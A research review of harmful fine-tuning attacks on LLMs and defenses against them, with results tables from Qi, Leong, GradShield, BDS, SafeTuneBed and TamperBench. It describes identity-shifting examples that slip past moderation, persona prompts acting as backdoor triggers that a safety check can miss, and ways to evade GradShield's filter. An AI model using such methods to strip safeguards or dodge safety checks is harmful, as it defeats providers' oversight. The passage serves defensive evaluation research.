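Minseon Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that much of the damage from benign data comes from poor training choices rather than fine-tuning itself. They cut the share of unsafe responses, measured by keyword matching, from 16% to about 5% with no loss of usefulness by choosing better settings, such as the learning rate and batch size. They also propose keeping a moving average of the weights during training, which holds the model closer to the original.

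Other experiments support part of this argument. Qi and colleagues found that a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally worsened the damage from fine-tuning on Alpaca, and suggested that large, unstable updates were responsible. The number of updates could be another cause, since smaller batches mean more updates per epoch. One epoch on 52,000 examples takes about 400 updates with a batch size of 128 and about 3,250 with a batch size of 16. Separating the two causes would require keeping the number of updates fixed.

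Benign data had a mild effect in Huang and colleagues' benchmark partly because they used a low learning rate, which they chose partly for safety. But the low rate is probably not the main reason, because their SST-2 runs used half the learning rate of Qi and colleagues' Alpaca run and had about ten times as many updates (4,000).

Training settings alone don't explain the damage. Qi and colleagues followed the official recommendations for Llama-2 and still measured a harmfulness rate of 16.1%, although the settings Meta recommends for general use may not be the safest. The DataShield results are stronger evidence that the choice of examples also matters, because they compare training sets of the same size under the same settings. Removing the riskiest fifth of Alpaca instead of a random fifth lowered the average ASR from 38.1% to 13.4%.

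Results for longer training are mixed. Qi and colleagues found that more epochs on Alpaca did not necessarily increase the harmfulness rate, perhaps because an overfitted model also becomes worse at writing harmful answers. In the SPF experiments, the ASR rose with every increase in epochs. At the same learning rate and batch size, SQL did more damage than GSM8K in these experiments, but the SQL dataset is eight to ten times larger, so models trained on it also received many more updates.

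The approximation for the refusal loss shows how both explanations can be right. The learning rate and the number of updates determine how far each conflict moves the model, while the data determine how often and how strongly the gradients conflict. A provider controls the settings and can reduce the damage for every customer at almost no cost. An attacker who uploads the 100 riskiest benign examples would still do more damage than a customer who uploads 100 random ones.

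The argument also affects how much of the safety improvement can be attributed to a defense. If the undefended baseline uses a poorly chosen learning rate, a better setting could have avoided some of the damage that the defense prevents. A fair comparison on benign data would first tune the baseline for both accuracy and safety, then measure what the defense adds.

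## Do defenses hold against identity-shifting data?

Identity-shifting data contain no harmful requests or answers, yet ten such examples can make an aligned model comply with most harmful requests. Adding refusals to the training data has worked well against this attack, and so has removing the examples that most weaken the model's tendency to refuse. Content filters do worse, and there is little direct evidence about defenses that simulate harmful training, such as Booster.

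### What the ten examples teach

Qi and colleagues designed the examples to show what an attacker could do if a provider's moderation caught all openly harmful data. Every example has a system prompt that gives the model a new name and tells it to obey the user completely. In some examples the model restates this identity, and in the others it gives a fixed statement of agreement before carrying out a harmless request. The new identity and the opening agreement both come from techniques common in jailbreak prompts. Goel and colleagues later reused the system prompt.

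None of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged the identity-shifting examples, and neither did their GPT-4 judge, which had caught all the explicitly harmful pairs.

They fine-tuned two models on the ten examples alone. The table shows the harmfulness rate on their 330 test prompts.

| Model | Before | 3 epochs | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 7.3% | 49.1% | 87.3% |
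| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 54.2% | 72.1% | 68.2% |

The Llama-2 runs used a batch size of 10, so each epoch was a single weight update, and three updates were enough to make the model comply with more than half of the prompts. The small drop between 5 and 10 epochs is within sampling error. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more epochs, but OpenAI controlled the other training settings, so the difference may be weak evidence of how robust the two models were.

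Ten identity-shifting examples raised Llama-2's harmfulness rate more than ten explicitly harmful ones, which raised it to 50.0% in five epochs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, explicitly harmful data had the larger effect, with a rate of 88.8% after five epochs compared with 49.1% for identity-shifting data.

### The test used the persona prompt too

Qi and colleagues tested the models with the persona prompt in place and worded each harmful request like the requests in the training examples. Before fine-tuning, the models gave no answers with the worst grade under the same conditions, and the persona prompt often triggered a refusal. The prompt alone therefore can't explain the increase after fine-tuning.

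However, these results come from tests that use the attacker's prompt and wording, so they don't show how the same model would answer a plain request from an ordinary user. This matters to a provider, whose safety test would probably use plain requests, but not to an attacker who wants the harmful answers and can supply the prompt. If the model's obedience depends on the persona prompt, the prompt works like a backdoor trigger, and a plain test could miss most of the damage.

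The system prompt also complicates the comparison with explicitly harmful data. For models fine-tuned on that data, Qi and colleagues used a milder system prompt in testing, which told the model to carry out the user's instructions. Their highest rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 87.3% for identity-shifting data and 91.8% for explicitly harmful data, were therefore measured with different prompts.

There is some evidence that the attack doesn't depend on the persona prompt. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat without system prompts during fine-tuning, and the harmfulness score hardly changed. But a model that never saw the prompt in training couldn't have learned to tie its behavior to it. Training with the persona prompt and then sending plain requests would settle the question.

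### The two attacks damage different parts of a refusal

Leong and colleagues asked whether explicitly harmful data and identity-shifting data break a model in the same way. They divided a refusal into three stages: recognizing that a request is harmful, beginning the answer in a refusing tone, and completing the refusal without adding anything unsafe.

For the identity-shifting attack, they used the ten examples from Qi and colleagues. For the explicitly harmful attack, they took ten requests from AdvBench, had an uncensored model answer them, and checked the answers by hand. Each attack raised the average harmfulness grade from about 1 to about 4.5 out of 5. They then compared versions of the two models with similar grades, so that any internal differences would not be due to one attack being stronger.

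**Recognition.** They tested this stage with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. At each layer, they computed the direction

$$d = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

where each x̄ is the aligned model's average activation over harmful or harmless requests. An activation that points along d indicates a harmful request. In the aligned model, this probe separated the two kinds of request from about layer 14 to the last layer. In the model attacked with harmful data, it worked until about layer 19 and then got much worse. In the identity-shifted model, it worked almost as well as in the aligned one. The identity-shifted model still represented harmful requests as different from harmless ones, and it complied anyway.

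The distance between each attacked model's activations and the aligned model's showed a similar contrast. Harmful data moved the activations much further on harmful requests than on harmless ones, while identity-shifting data moved them about equally on both. Leong and colleagues conclude that the identity shift is orthogonal to the harmfulness direction. The intact probe supports this conclusion, but the distances alone can't establish it because they don't measure the direction of the movement.

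Leong and colleagues measured how each attack changed the logits of common first tokens in answers to harmful requests. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities.

| Attack | Average change, tokens that became less likely | Average change, tokens that became more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly harmful data | −7.0 | +4.1 |
| Identity-shifting data | −3.9 | +3.9 |

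The tokens that fell were mostly openings of refusals, such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". Those that rose mostly begin answers that comply. If the logit of a complying token changes by Δ_c and that of a refusing token by Δ_r, the odds of the first over the second are multiplied by

$$e^{\Delta_c - \Delta_r}$$

The averages in the table give a factor of about 66,000 for harmful data and 2,400 for identity-shifting data. These figures are rough because the values vary widely between tokens, but either factor could reverse a strong preference for refusing. Suppressing refusals accounts for nearly two-thirds of the change in the exponent with harmful data, while promoting agreement accounts for half of it with identity-shifting data.

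The changes also came from different layers. Harmful data weakened the contribution of layers 18 to 23 to the refusal tokens, about where the probe began to fail. Identity-shifting data left that contribution mostly intact, but strengthened agreement in the upper layers enough to outweigh it.

Leong and colleagues also forced the two attacked models to begin with a refusal, using up to 50 tokens from the aligned model. Even with the longest openings, both models still produced unsafe text about half as often as they did without one. The identity-shifted model usually did worse than the other, so its damage extended beyond its first few words. Adding a system prompt that encourages safe behavior helped only a little.

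This study covers one model and one set of ten examples per attack. Larger harmful datasets might also damage recognition in earlier layers, and other models may organize refusals differently.

### Why a defense against one attack may miss the other

The probability of a harmful answer has two parts, which add when written as logarithms:

$$\log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{request}) = \log P(\text{opening} \mid \text{request}) + \log P(\text{rest} \mid \text{request}, \text{opening})$$

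Training on harmful answers makes a model more likely both to open by agreeing and to continue with harmful content. Identity-shifting data contain no harmful text, so they mainly raise the probability of an agreeing opening. That is enough to produce a harmful answer if the model can already continue one after agreeing. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) is named after this weakness in safety training, which mostly changes the start of a response.

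Booster simulates training on complete harmful answers, so it should work best against uploaded data that changes the model in similar ways. Identity-shifting data could produce the same harmful behavior through changes that the simulation hardly covers.

Defenses might still partly work against identity-shifting data, because the two attacks overlap. Both made refusals less likely and openings such as "Here" and "To" more likely. A defense that protects the first tokens could therefore help against either attack. Constrained SFT does this by limiting how much fine-tuning can change those tokens' probabilities.

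However, protecting only the opening words of an answer could fail against explicitly harmful data, because those examples also train the rest of the answer and weaken the model's ability to recognize harm. Leong and colleagues conclude that different attacks need different defenses.

### Adding refusals to the upload

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for ten epochs on the ten identity-shifting examples plus a few safety examples.

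| Safety examples added | Harmfulness rate | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.3% | 4.67 |
| 3 | 43.3% | 3.00 |
| 5 | 40.0% | 3.06 |
| 10 | 13.0% | 1.58 |

Adding three refusals to the fine-tuning data halved the rate, and adding ten cut it to 13.0%, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. Explicitly harmful data mixed with an equal number of refusals left a higher rate, 23.0%, but that run used 100 examples of each and half as many epochs.

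Leong and colleagues' results suggest why refusals might work well against identity-shifting data. If the model still recognizes harmful requests after training on this data, a few refusals may be enough to reconnect that recognition to refusing. After training on harmful answers, less of the recognition reaches the upper layers, so there is less to reconnect. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies probed a model after adding the refusals.

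A provider can't reliably add one refusal for each identity-shifting example, because it doesn't know how many an upload contains. But a hundred refusals are few compared with the size of a normal upload, so a provider could add them to every run.

### The GradShield comparison

The original attack used only the ten examples. Testing the data inside an ordinary upload requires more examples. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* extended the set by hand to 100 examples, because ten were too few to fill a batch of 64, and trained on them for 25 epochs.

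In the GradShield experiments, Hu and colleagues replaced the openly harmful examples in their summarization mixture with 100 identity-shifting examples. They trained for five epochs and repeated each run with five random seeds. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), its standard deviation across seeds, and GPT-4.1's average grade.

| Defense | ASR | Standard deviation | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
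| Before fine-tuning | 0.00 | – | 1.00 |
| None | 0.75 | 0.116 | 3.75 |
| Safe LoRA | 0.62 | 0.286 | 3.27 |
| Llama Guard filter | 0.53 | 0.254 | 2.98 |
| OpenAI moderation filter | 0.29 | 0.135 | 1.92 |
| BackdoorAlign | 0.11 | 0.166 | 1.37 |
| SafeInstr | 0.08 | 0.036 | 1.24 |
| GradShield | 0.01 | 0.008 | 1.01 |

The ASR counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, including answers that accept the persona but give no harmful help. Such answers seem to have been uncommon. If every refusal received a grade of 1, the undefended model's other answers averaged about 4.7, close to full compliance.

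All the defended models learned the summarization task about as well as the undefended one. Their summaries scored between 0.51 and 0.53, up from 0.34 before fine-tuning.

Safe LoRA made no clear difference, since its improvement of 0.13 is about one standard error. Llama Guard's improvement of 0.22 is also uncertain, although this safety classifier had been the strongest of the earlier defenses on the openly harmful LAT-Harm data, where it cut the ASR to 0.07.

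The result for OpenAI's moderation filter is puzzling because Hu and colleagues found that its scores couldn't distinguish identity-shifting data from benign data. A filter that removed nothing would have left the ASR near 0.75, so this one must have removed some examples that mattered, perhaps because the extended set includes a few that look more suspicious than the original ten.

SafeInstr and BackdoorAlign, which both add refusals, did far better on identity-shifting data than on LAT-Harm, where their ASRs were 0.93 and 0.84. The reversal fits the mechanism that Leong and colleagues describe but doesn't prove it, since the identity-shifting runs also used three times the learning rate and two more epochs.

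*Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024), which introduced BackdoorAlign, also reports that the defense remains effective against an identity-shifting attack. In the GradShield experiments, the standard deviation of ASR across seeds was larger than the average, so the protection was unreliable. Four runs near 0.03 and one above 0.4, for instance, would produce such a spread.

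### Why GradShield catches these examples

GradShield does not judge whether an example's text is harmful. It estimates what training on the example would do to the model's first word. Its safety score for a harmful request is

$$S = \text{logit}(\text{"I"}) - \text{logit}(\text{"Sure"})$$

where "I" stands for the usual opening of a refusal and "Sure" for compliance. The harmfulness score of an uploaded example is then the dot product

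$$g\big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0, x)\big) \cdot \nabla_\theta S(\theta_0)$$

Here θ₀ is the model before fine-tuning, L is the loss on the example x, and g turns the gradient into the direction of the optimizer's update. Training moves the weights opposite to this vector, so a large positive product means the example would lower S. GradShield removes examples with unusually high scores and fine-tunes the original model again on the rest.

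This suits identity-shifting data because they mainly affect the opening words. Leong and colleagues found that the identity shift lowered the logit of "I" in Llama-2 by 6.6 and raised the logit of "Sure" by 1.4, so S would have fallen by about 8. Explicitly harmful data lowered the logit of "I" even more, by 14.9. The same score can therefore detect both kinds of data even though their text has little in common.

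An attacker who knew the method might try to write examples that leave these two tokens alone. Hu and colleagues tested a simple version of this attack with explicitly harmful data by rewriting every harmful answer to begin with "I". The ASR was 1.00 without a defense and 0.07 with GradShield. They did not report the same test for identity-shifting data.

The persona prompt may be a bigger problem. GradShield first fine-tunes the model on the whole upload and checks its safety, and filters the data only if the model fails. Hu and colleagues assume this check is reliable and exclude backdoor attacks that could fool it. If a model obeyed harmful requests only under the persona prompt, it would pass a check that used requests without that prompt, and the filter would never run.

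Their own tests may have used the persona prompt. Before any fine-tuning, the model's attack success rate was 0.00 in the identity-shifting comparison but 0.04 in the comparison with openly harmful data, although both used AdvBench questions. The persona prompt could explain the difference if it triggers refusals in an untouched model, but so could a different sample of questions. Providers can't assume they will know which prompt to use.

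### A persona prompt on harmful data

The Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS) paper, by a different group of Hu and colleagues, also tests identity shifting by putting an identity-shifting prompt before every example in the usual mixture of SST-2 and unsafe BeaverTails answers. The table compares the harmful score with and without that prompt.

| p | Booster, no persona prompt | Booster, persona prompt | BDS, no persona prompt | BDS, persona prompt |
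|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.30% | 16.20% | 1.20% | 1.60% |
| 0.3 | 40.60% | 48.40% | 1.20% | 1.50% |
| 0.6 | 76.90% | 77.40% | 1.50% | 1.50% |
| 0.8 | 76.30% | 77.40% | 1.60% | 1.70% |

With the persona prompt, the harmful score stayed between 1.5% and 1.7% for BDS but rose to 77.4% for Booster. Both models still classified more than 91% of the SST-2 sentences correctly.

Unlike the original ten examples, this upload contains 100 to 800 openly harmful answers, which a content filter could look for and which cause most of the damage to the Booster model. The persona prompt added about 8 points at p = 0.1 and p = 0.3 and almost nothing at the higher ratios, where Booster had already failed. These results don't show whether Booster or BDS would resist harmless-looking persona examples.

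The BDS update rule gives some reason for doubt. Leaving out constants and noise, the weight w of example i changes in proportion to

$$-s_i\,\big(\ell_i - \bar{\ell}\,\big)$$

where s_i is the example's current share of the total weight, ℓ_i is its loss, and ℓ̄ is the weighted average loss of the upload. An example loses influence when its loss is above the average. Harmful answers stay above it because they conflict with the provider's safety data, and a persona prompt doesn't remove that conflict.

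Persona examples have no harmful answers to conflict with the safety data. Their loss might be high at first because the text is unusual, and BDS would then reduce their weight for a reason unrelated to safety. But they are short and repetitive, so the model could learn them quickly. Their loss would then fall, and their weight could recover.

If the upload contained only the ten examples, BDS would mostly compare them with one another and would have no lower-loss benign data to favor. The protection would then depend on the safety examples that BDS trains on at the same time, much as in SafeInstr. Hu and colleagues tested a similar case at p = 1, where every uploaded example was harmful. For that run they used 5,000 safety examples instead of 1,000 to make the defense more stable, and the harmful score was 1.80%.

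## Can results from different papers be compared?

Harmful scores from different papers are rarely comparable, even when the papers use the same model, benign task and mixing ratio. Researchers have tested most defenses on only one kind of attack data, and the harmful scores of two versions of the same starting model can differ by more than the attack changes either score. Shared benchmarks remove some of these differences by running several defenses under the same conditions, but existing benchmarks cover only part of the data that can damage a model.

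### Which attack data has each defense faced?

The survey by Huang and colleagues lists the attack data used to test 31 defenses. The table counts the survey's entries, first as classified there and then after a correction. The survey counts Vaccine, T-Vaccine (a version that perturbs only some layers), Booster, Lisa and Antidote as tested on benign data because their experiments include p = 0. For Vaccine and Booster, the p = 0 column uses SST-2, which does little damage to refusals and so hardly tests a defense. The corrected column counts all five as tested on harmful data only.

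| Attack data | As classified | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 11 | 16 |
| Benign only | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful and benign | 10 | 5 |

After the correction, Safe LoRA, SafetyLock, SPPFT and ML-LR are the four defenses tested on both openly harmful examples and ordinary benign data. SafetyLock adjusts the output of selected attention heads after training, SPPFT freezes the layers that matter most for safety, and ML-LR trains the fragile parts of the model at a lower learning rate. Security Vectors also counts as tested on harmful and benign data, but its benign data were identity-shifting examples. Only the entry for SafetyLock covers all three types of data.

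At least four of the 31 defenses have been tested on identity-shifting data, but the survey's entries show only two, Security Vectors and SafetyLock. The survey lists BackdoorAlign and Constrained SFT under harmful data only, although the papers that introduced them also include identity-shifting attacks.

The entry for TAR is also incomplete. It mentions one harmful dataset, HH-RLHF, but *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* also describes 26 attacks on a biosecurity safeguard and 24 in the chemical security and cybersecurity settings. These attacks vary the fine-tuning dataset, optimizer, learning rate and number of steps. TAR's resistance varied when the attacker trained only a small set of added weights or used some learning rates outside the range simulated during the defense.

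The tally leaves out eight defenses from the survey's main list, all from December 2024 or later. Seven of them take their harmful data from BeaverTails, so newer papers may be easier to compare with one another, but they add little evidence about other datasets.

Huang and colleagues decline to rank the defenses because the papers test different kinds of attack and use different datasets. The defenses also start from different kinds of model. In the survey's main list, 20 start from a model that has already had safety training and 17 from one that has not.

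### Tracing a gap of 39 points

The undefended Llama-2-7B had a harmful score (HS) of 55.20% in the Vaccine experiments, which used BeaverTails, and 15.79% when Nguyen and colleagues attacked it with PureBad. Both experiments mixed 100 harmful examples with 900 from SST-2. The gap is not enough to conclude that PureBad is a much weaker attack, because the experiments also differed in several other ways.

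| | Vaccine experiments | Nguyen and colleagues, PureBad test |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended HS at p = 0.1 | 55.20% | 15.79% |
| Harmful source | Unsafe pairs from BeaverTails | 100 hand-checked pairs |
| n | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benign task | SST-2 | SST-2 |
| Starting model | Llama-2-7B, aligned on 2,000 examples | Llama-2-7B, aligned on 4,972 examples |
| HS at p = 0 | 48.60% | 2.05% (measured with GSM8K) |
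| Weight updates | 4,000 | about 1,250 |
| Test questions | 500 from BeaverTails | 699 from its evaluation set |
| Scorer | BeaverTails moderation model | BeaverTails moderation model |

The scores at p = 0 differ by about 47 points, more than the 39-point gap after the attack. A fairer comparison uses the share of safe answers that the attack turned into unsafe ones. In the second pair of rows below, both papers use BeaverTails as the harmful source, at p = 0.2.

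| Setup | Harmful source | p | HS at p = 0 | HS after the attack | Safe answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine experiments | BeaverTails | 0.1 | 48.60% | 55.20% | 13% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | PureBad | 0.1 | about 2% | 15.79% | 14% |
| Vaccine experiments | BeaverTails | 0.2 | 48.60% | 60.00% | 22% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | BeaverTails | 0.2 | about 2% | 36.29% | 35% |

The two attacks did almost the same damage at p = 0.1, but at p = 0.2 the attack with the lower final score did more. The 2% comes from GSM8K because the sweep over p used that task, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact value. For any SST-2 score between 0% and 5% at p = 0, the losses for Nguyen and colleagues would be 11–16% and 33–36%.

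Whether a defense appears to work can also depend on the starting model. At p = 0.2 with SST-2, Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 60.00% to 56.60% in its own paper. When Nguyen and colleagues tested it with the same base model, benign task, harmful dataset, ratio and scorer, Vaccine raised the score from 36.29% to 44.16%. It also raised the score on Gemma2-9B (from 40.77% to 51.65%) but lowered it on Qwen2-7B (from 33.86% to 29.80%). This is weak evidence against Vaccine because, as with TAR, another team's baseline run may use unsuitable settings. It is better evidence that a harmful score can't be copied from one paper's table into another's.

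Results can agree when the setups are close enough. The Booster experiments and those of Nguyen and colleagues both started from a well-aligned Llama-2-7B and fine-tuned it on GSM8K with p = 0.1, n = 1,000 and 20 epochs. Without a defense, the harmful scores were 14.80% and 15.59%. With Booster, they differed more, at 6.40% and 2.91%, so Booster reduced harmful answers by 57% in the first paper and 81% in the second. Even with setups this similar, a reader could trust that Booster helps but not the size of its effect.

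### SafeTuneBed

A shared benchmark removes these differences by running every defense in the same code. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) found that more than 60% of 24 recent defenses used a combination of datasets that no other defense used. Its toolkit has seven benign tasks, each in three versions, with 0%, 5% and 30% of the examples taken from the harmful data in BeaverTails. All runs start from Llama-2-7B-Chat and use LoRA.

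The number of harmful exposures still varies widely between tasks, because Hossain and colleagues took each task's training schedule from earlier papers. The table is based on the assumption that harmful examples replace benign ones, as is usual.

| Benign task | n | Epochs | Harmful exposures at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 5,000 | 20 | 30,000 |
| AG News | 5,000 | 20 | 30,000 |
| GSM8K | 5,000 | 50 | 75,000 |
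| SAMSum | 1,000 | 10 | 3,000 |
| SQL generation | 1,000 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Alpaca | 50,098 | 1 | about 15,000 |
| Dolly | 14,624 | 1 | about 4,400 |

The benchmark can therefore compare defenses on the same task, but a difference between tasks could come from the task or from the 25-fold range in exposures.

Hossain and colleagues compared Vaccine and Lisa with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. They measured attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench by searching for refusal phrases, and had GPT-4o-mini grade answers from 1 to 5.

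With no harmful data, Lisa was less safe than both ordinary fine-tuning and Vaccine. Its ASR reached 39% on some tasks, while theirs stayed between 12% and 25%. With 30% harmful data, Lisa was the safest of the three. On Alpaca, its ASR was 18.6%, against 38.5% for both of the others, and its average grade was 2.01, against 3.53 for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.28 for Vaccine. Lisa would therefore look like a poor defense in a paper that tested only benign data, but a good one in a paper that tested only the 30% mixture. Lisa also did worse than no defense on benign data in the GuardSpace experiments, so that result probably isn't specific to one benchmark.

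The result for Vaccine is less reliable. Hossain and colleagues set its perturbation size, ρ, to 0.1. In the original Vaccine experiments, that setting gave a harmful score of 56.80%, slightly worse than the undefended model's 55.20%, while ρ = 2 gave 49.00%. SafeTuneBed may therefore have tested Vaccine at a strength that gives no protection. A shared benchmark compares defenses fairly only if each one runs with suitable settings.

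The scorer also counts any fully compliant answer that contains "illegal" or "OpenAI" as a refusal, because both words are on its list of refusal phrases. A judge model avoids that error, which is a good reason to report both measures, as Hossain and colleagues do.

In the reported experiments, general ability hardly changed. Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, stayed at about 46% for both ordinary fine-tuning and Lisa. MMLU doesn't measure whether Lisa let the model learn the customer's task, and some defenses with low harmful scores fail to do that. All the harmful examples came from BeaverTails, and the experiments included no identity-shifting data.

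### TamperBench

The same group later built *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for open-weight models, where the attacker controls the whole training run. *TamperBench* cites a review that found a large gap between what defense papers claim and what outside researchers find. The papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but in tests by other teams the best defenses have lasted only several hundred.

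TamperBench covers 21 models and nine attacks. Two of the attacks fine-tune on benign data, six fine-tune on harmful data, and one perturbs the model's internal representations while it answers. For most pairs of model and attack, TamperBench tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the search could choose a broken model. Qwen3-8B, for example, looked very harmful after one attack, but its MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%, so it probably couldn't have given much useful help.

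The harmfulness score comes from StrongREJECT, which rates each answer from 0 to 1 by whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. All 21 models reached at least 0.74 under their strongest attack. That attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful training examples with a jailbreak prompt. Jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84 across models, compared with 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning of all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA.

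Hossain and colleagues then applied seven alignment-stage defenses to three 8-billion-parameter models. TAR lowered the average harmfulness under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models. Booster and three other defenses stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from about 0.4 to less than 0.1, and the attacks still worked.

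These results seem to contradict the service benchmarks, in which Booster does well. A second experiment may explain the difference. The team limited the attack to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, which is much closer to a customer's upload, and tuned each defense's settings against it. Against this weaker attack, a tuned Booster lowered the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of the base version of Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every defense they tuned. Booster's results therefore depend on the attack's budget, the base model and how well its settings suit them, so a score reported without those details could make it look either strong or weak.

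The effect of CRL, a defense that reshapes the model's internal representations, also depended on whether the fine-tuning data was benign or harmful. The released version reduced average harmfulness after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but average harmfulness after malicious attacks was 0.85 with or without CRL.

TamperBench also offers a rough check on whether different safety tests agree. Across the attacks, increases in the StrongREJECT score correlated at 0.71 with increases on JailbreakBench, but at only 0.54 with increases on the 330 policy-based instructions that Qi and colleagues wrote. Two papers that use different tests could easily rank the same defenses differently, even with the same data and models.

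TamperBench focuses on attackers who train with their own settings, and it runs its jailbreak-tuning attacks on harmful data alone, so it offers little evidence about mixing ratios. SafeTuneBed varies the ratio but uses only one harmful source. A provider that wants to know whether a defense would still work after fine-tuning on a customer's uploaded data needs parts of both toolkits.

### Which data conditions should a paper test?

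Five fine-tuning runs would cover the data conditions that have changed the ranking of defenses or caused a defense to fail. The ratios and sizes below are examples that fit the evidence, not thresholds.

| Training data | p | n | Harmful examples | Why the run is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, such as Alpaca | 0 | The whole dataset | 0 | Ordinary instructions weaken refusals, and SST-2 hides this |
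| A learnable task plus examples from the defender's source | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 | Small amounts of contamination are the most plausible case |
| The same task and source, with more harmful examples | 0.3 | 1,000 | 300 | Vaccine and Booster lose their advantage as the number rises |
| The same task plus harmful examples from another source | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | RepNoise failed when the harmful data changed |
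| The same task plus identity-shifting examples | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | Content filters miss most of these examples |

The benign task should leave the aligned model room to improve, as a task such as summarization does. These runs are a minimum. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that harmful content can also be hidden inside otherwise benign examples, which a plain mixture doesn't test for.

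A paper should report the following for every run:

- **Source.** The paper should name the dataset, explain how the researchers chose examples from it, and state whether any question also appears in the alignment or test data.
- **p, n and the number of harmful examples.** With the number of epochs and the batch size, these let a reader calculate the exposures and weight updates. The paper should also make clear whether harmful examples replace benign ones or come on top of them.
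- **Starting HS.** The paper should give the harmful score before any customer fine-tuning for both the defended and the undefended model, measured with the same questions and scorer as the final score. A score at p = 0 on the same benign task would also separate the damage from the harmful examples from the damage of fine-tuning itself.
- **Undefended HS after the same run.** This matters most for the run with another source, where the strength of the attack may change along with the data.

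A paper that fine-tunes on a subset of a benign dataset should also specify which examples it used. A paper that fine-tunes on identity-shifting data should also report the harmful score both with and without the persona prompt.

Running each condition with and without the defense, on three random seeds, takes 30 fine-tuning runs. That is feasible with LoRA and 1,000 examples, though the full Alpaca run would take longer. A team that can't do all 30 would lose less by comparing fewer defenses than by using fewer seeds, because RepNoise's harmful score has varied by nearly 30 points between seeds.
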